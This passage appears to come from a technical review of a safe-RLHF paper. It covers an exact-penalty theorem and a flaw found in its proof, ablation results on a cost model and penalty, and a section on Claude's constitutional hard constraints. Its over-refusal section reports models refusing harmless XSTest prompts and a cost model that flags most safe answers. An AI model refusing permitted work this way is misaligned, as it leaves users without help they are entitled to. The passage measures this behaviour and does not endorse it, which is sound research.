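where J_R is the average reward and J_C is the average cost minus the limit d. This is the exact penalty with c written as λ. In the two-answer example above, any λ of 1 or more gives the risky answer exactly 30% of the time, so the designer no longer has to hit a precise value.

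They also replace the cost model with a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that they fine-tuned on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, without pairwise comparisons. The new model gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. In training, the penalty applies whenever the average score in a batch exceeds the limit.

Their main theorem concerns an optimal policy of this penalised problem. If rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, it states that such a policy earns at least as much as the constrained solution and exceeds the cost limit by at most ε whenever

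λ ≥ R_max/ε

The claim about reward holds because the constrained solution incurs no penalty, so a policy can match its penalised score only by earning at least as much reward. The proof of the claim about cost is by contradiction. If the optimal policy exceeded the limit by more than ε, its penalised score would be below R_max − λε, which is at most zero. But according to the proof, the constrained solution scores at least zero, so the policy would not be optimal.

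That last step holds only if the constrained solution's average reward isn't negative, and the theorem's assumptions allow it to be. Take R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, so λ = 10 should be enough. Suppose there are only two answers: one earns 1 and exceeds the limit by 0.15, and the other earns −1 and exactly meets the limit. Their penalised scores are −0.5 and −1, so the optimal policy exceeds the limit by 0.15, which is more than ε. Requiring λ ≥ 2R_max/ε fixes the proof. If all rewards are non-negative, the original condition is enough.

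The condition can also require a far larger λ than necessary. The required λ grows without limit as ε approaches zero, whereas an exact penalty removes the violation entirely once λ exceeds the multiplier, if a finite one exists. Pandit and colleagues set λ to 20 in their main experiments and don't use the bound to choose it. Their settings list a clipping range of 50 for scores. If rewards can reach 50, the original bound at λ = 20 allows an excess of 2.5 and the corrected bound allows 5, although the cost can't be larger than 1. The theorem also leaves out the KL term they add in training.

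The guarantee covers the average, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge, so individual answers can still fail. For example, with a limit of 0.5, a batch of four answers that score 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has an average of 0.325 and incurs no penalty.

### Separating the cost model from the penalty

Pandit and colleagues trained policies with each combination of cost model and objective. Human evaluators then judged the policies' answers to prompts from the researchers' own test set and from JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The table gives the percentage of answers judged safe and, in brackets, the percentage judged both safe and helpful.

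| Cost model | Objective | Own prompts | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | adjustable multiplier | 64.0 (59.2) | 57.0 (47.0) |
| Safe RLHF | fixed penalty on the excess | 70.3 (63.0) | 67.5 (62.5) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | adjustable multiplier | 75.3 (65.6) | 71.0 (64.5) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | fixed penalty on the excess | 93.6 (90.3) | 91.5 (85.5) |

On the researchers' own prompts, the new objective alone raised the share of safe answers by 6.3 percentage points and the new cost model alone raised it by 11.3. Together they raised it by 29.6 points, compared with 17.6 for the sum of their separate effects, plausibly because a fixed penalty works better when it applies to the answers that warrant it. The interaction was similar but weaker on JailbreakBench. WildGuard, an external safety classifier, ranked the four policies in the same order.

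The results support the fixed penalty as a practical method, but they don't show why it works. The two objectives differ in whether the weight is fixed, how large it is, and whether it applies to the whole cost or only to the excess. The cost models also use different scales, so a weight of 20 on a score between 0 and 1 isn't comparable to the same weight on the *Safe RLHF* score, which has no such bounds. A multiplier method with a better starting value or step size might have closed some of the gap.

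### A fixed weight of 30

Pandit and colleagues also compared two weight settings for their own method. With λ varying between 3 and 10, nearly half of the previously unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts moved below the safety line. With λ fixed at 30, all answers to both ordinary and jailbreak prompts fell below the line. But many of them had low rewards, and the researchers describe a significant drop in overall helpfulness.

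The researchers attribute the weaker safety of the first setting to the instability of a changing multiplier. However, the settings also differ in the size of the weight, and a weight of 3 to 10 may have been too small. Testing fixed weights of 5 and 10, and a varying weight centred on 30, would help separate the two explanations. The scores also come from the researchers' own reward and cost models, so they are less direct evidence about harm than the human judgements in the four-way comparison.

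The loss of helpfulness at a weight of 30 seems to come from training rather than from the optimum, because an exact penalty has the same optimum at any weight above its threshold. If the safety line of 0.5 was also the training limit, a policy whose answers all fall below it is stricter than the limit requires. The overshooting and the bias from noisy cost estimates that come with an oversized exact penalty could explain this. Checking would require estimating the multiplier and doing several runs at weights above it.

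### Refusing harmless requests

A model can become safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones that only sound dangerous. XSTest, a benchmark for such over-refusal, contains 250 harmless prompts with alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. Pandit and colleagues had people judge the answers of both trained models. The model from *Safe RLHF* correctly answered 221 of the harmless prompts and correctly refused 179 of the harmful ones. The model with the fixed penalty correctly answered 225 and correctly refused 191. At a weight of 20, the fixed penalty made the model safer without increasing over-refusal on this test.

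The cost models differed much more than the policies did. On 1,000 answers from the *Safe RLHF* test data, the original cost model caught all 534 unsafe answers but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. The new model, trained on the same data, missed 8 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 22 safe ones. Surprisingly, a policy trained with the original cost model still answered 88% of the harmless XSTest prompts. The KL formula suggests a reason. If the cost model scores nearly every answer to a prompt similarly high, most of the penalty cancels out, and only the differences between answers affect the policy.

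The figure of 422 is also hard to reconcile with *Safe RLHF*, which reports that its cost models classified between 84.5% and 95.6% of test answers correctly. The new test implies an accuracy of 57.8%. Different test examples or a different cut-off could account for some of the gap.

Pandit and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the pairwise comparisons. With k answers to a prompt, they count k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, and they calculate that about five answers are enough to raise the cost of a slightly worse but safe answer above zero. This doesn't match Dai and colleagues' loss, which includes both answers' safety labels in every comparison, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons. In the same example, where the better answer has a cost of −0.9, the loss with one label term per comparison gives the other safe answer a cost of −0.45,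 however many comparisons there are. The network may still confuse alarming words with harmful content, but the counting argument doesn't explain why.

Some refusals result from the definition of harm rather than from classifier error. Pandit and colleagues label any answer that could assist misuse as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. In one of their examples, a user asks for a dystopian plot in which citizens smuggle information past surveillance, and the answer suggests secret codes, hidden messages in art and the Tor browser. Their cost model scores this answer 0.994, and the human label is also "unsafe". A policy that learns to refuse this request is doing what the designer specified, and a more accurate classifier wouldn't change that.

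### Firm rules in Claude's constitution

Developers can also write prohibitions in ordinary language. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. In its announcement, Anthropic says that "hard constraints" cover especially high-stakes behaviours "in which Claude should never engage". *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by thezvi, quotes a passage of the constitution that places Claude's ethics "within the boundaries of the hard constraints".

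This wording presents the firm rules as boundaries and gives no weight for trading them off against other goals. Anthropic argues in its announcement that such rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable", but warns that people or models can apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. For most other behaviour, the company prefers to explain its reasons and rely on the model's judgement.

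The wording doesn't indicate how Anthropic computes rewards in training. A developer could train a model to respect the same boundary with demonstrations, a cost limit or a finite penalty.
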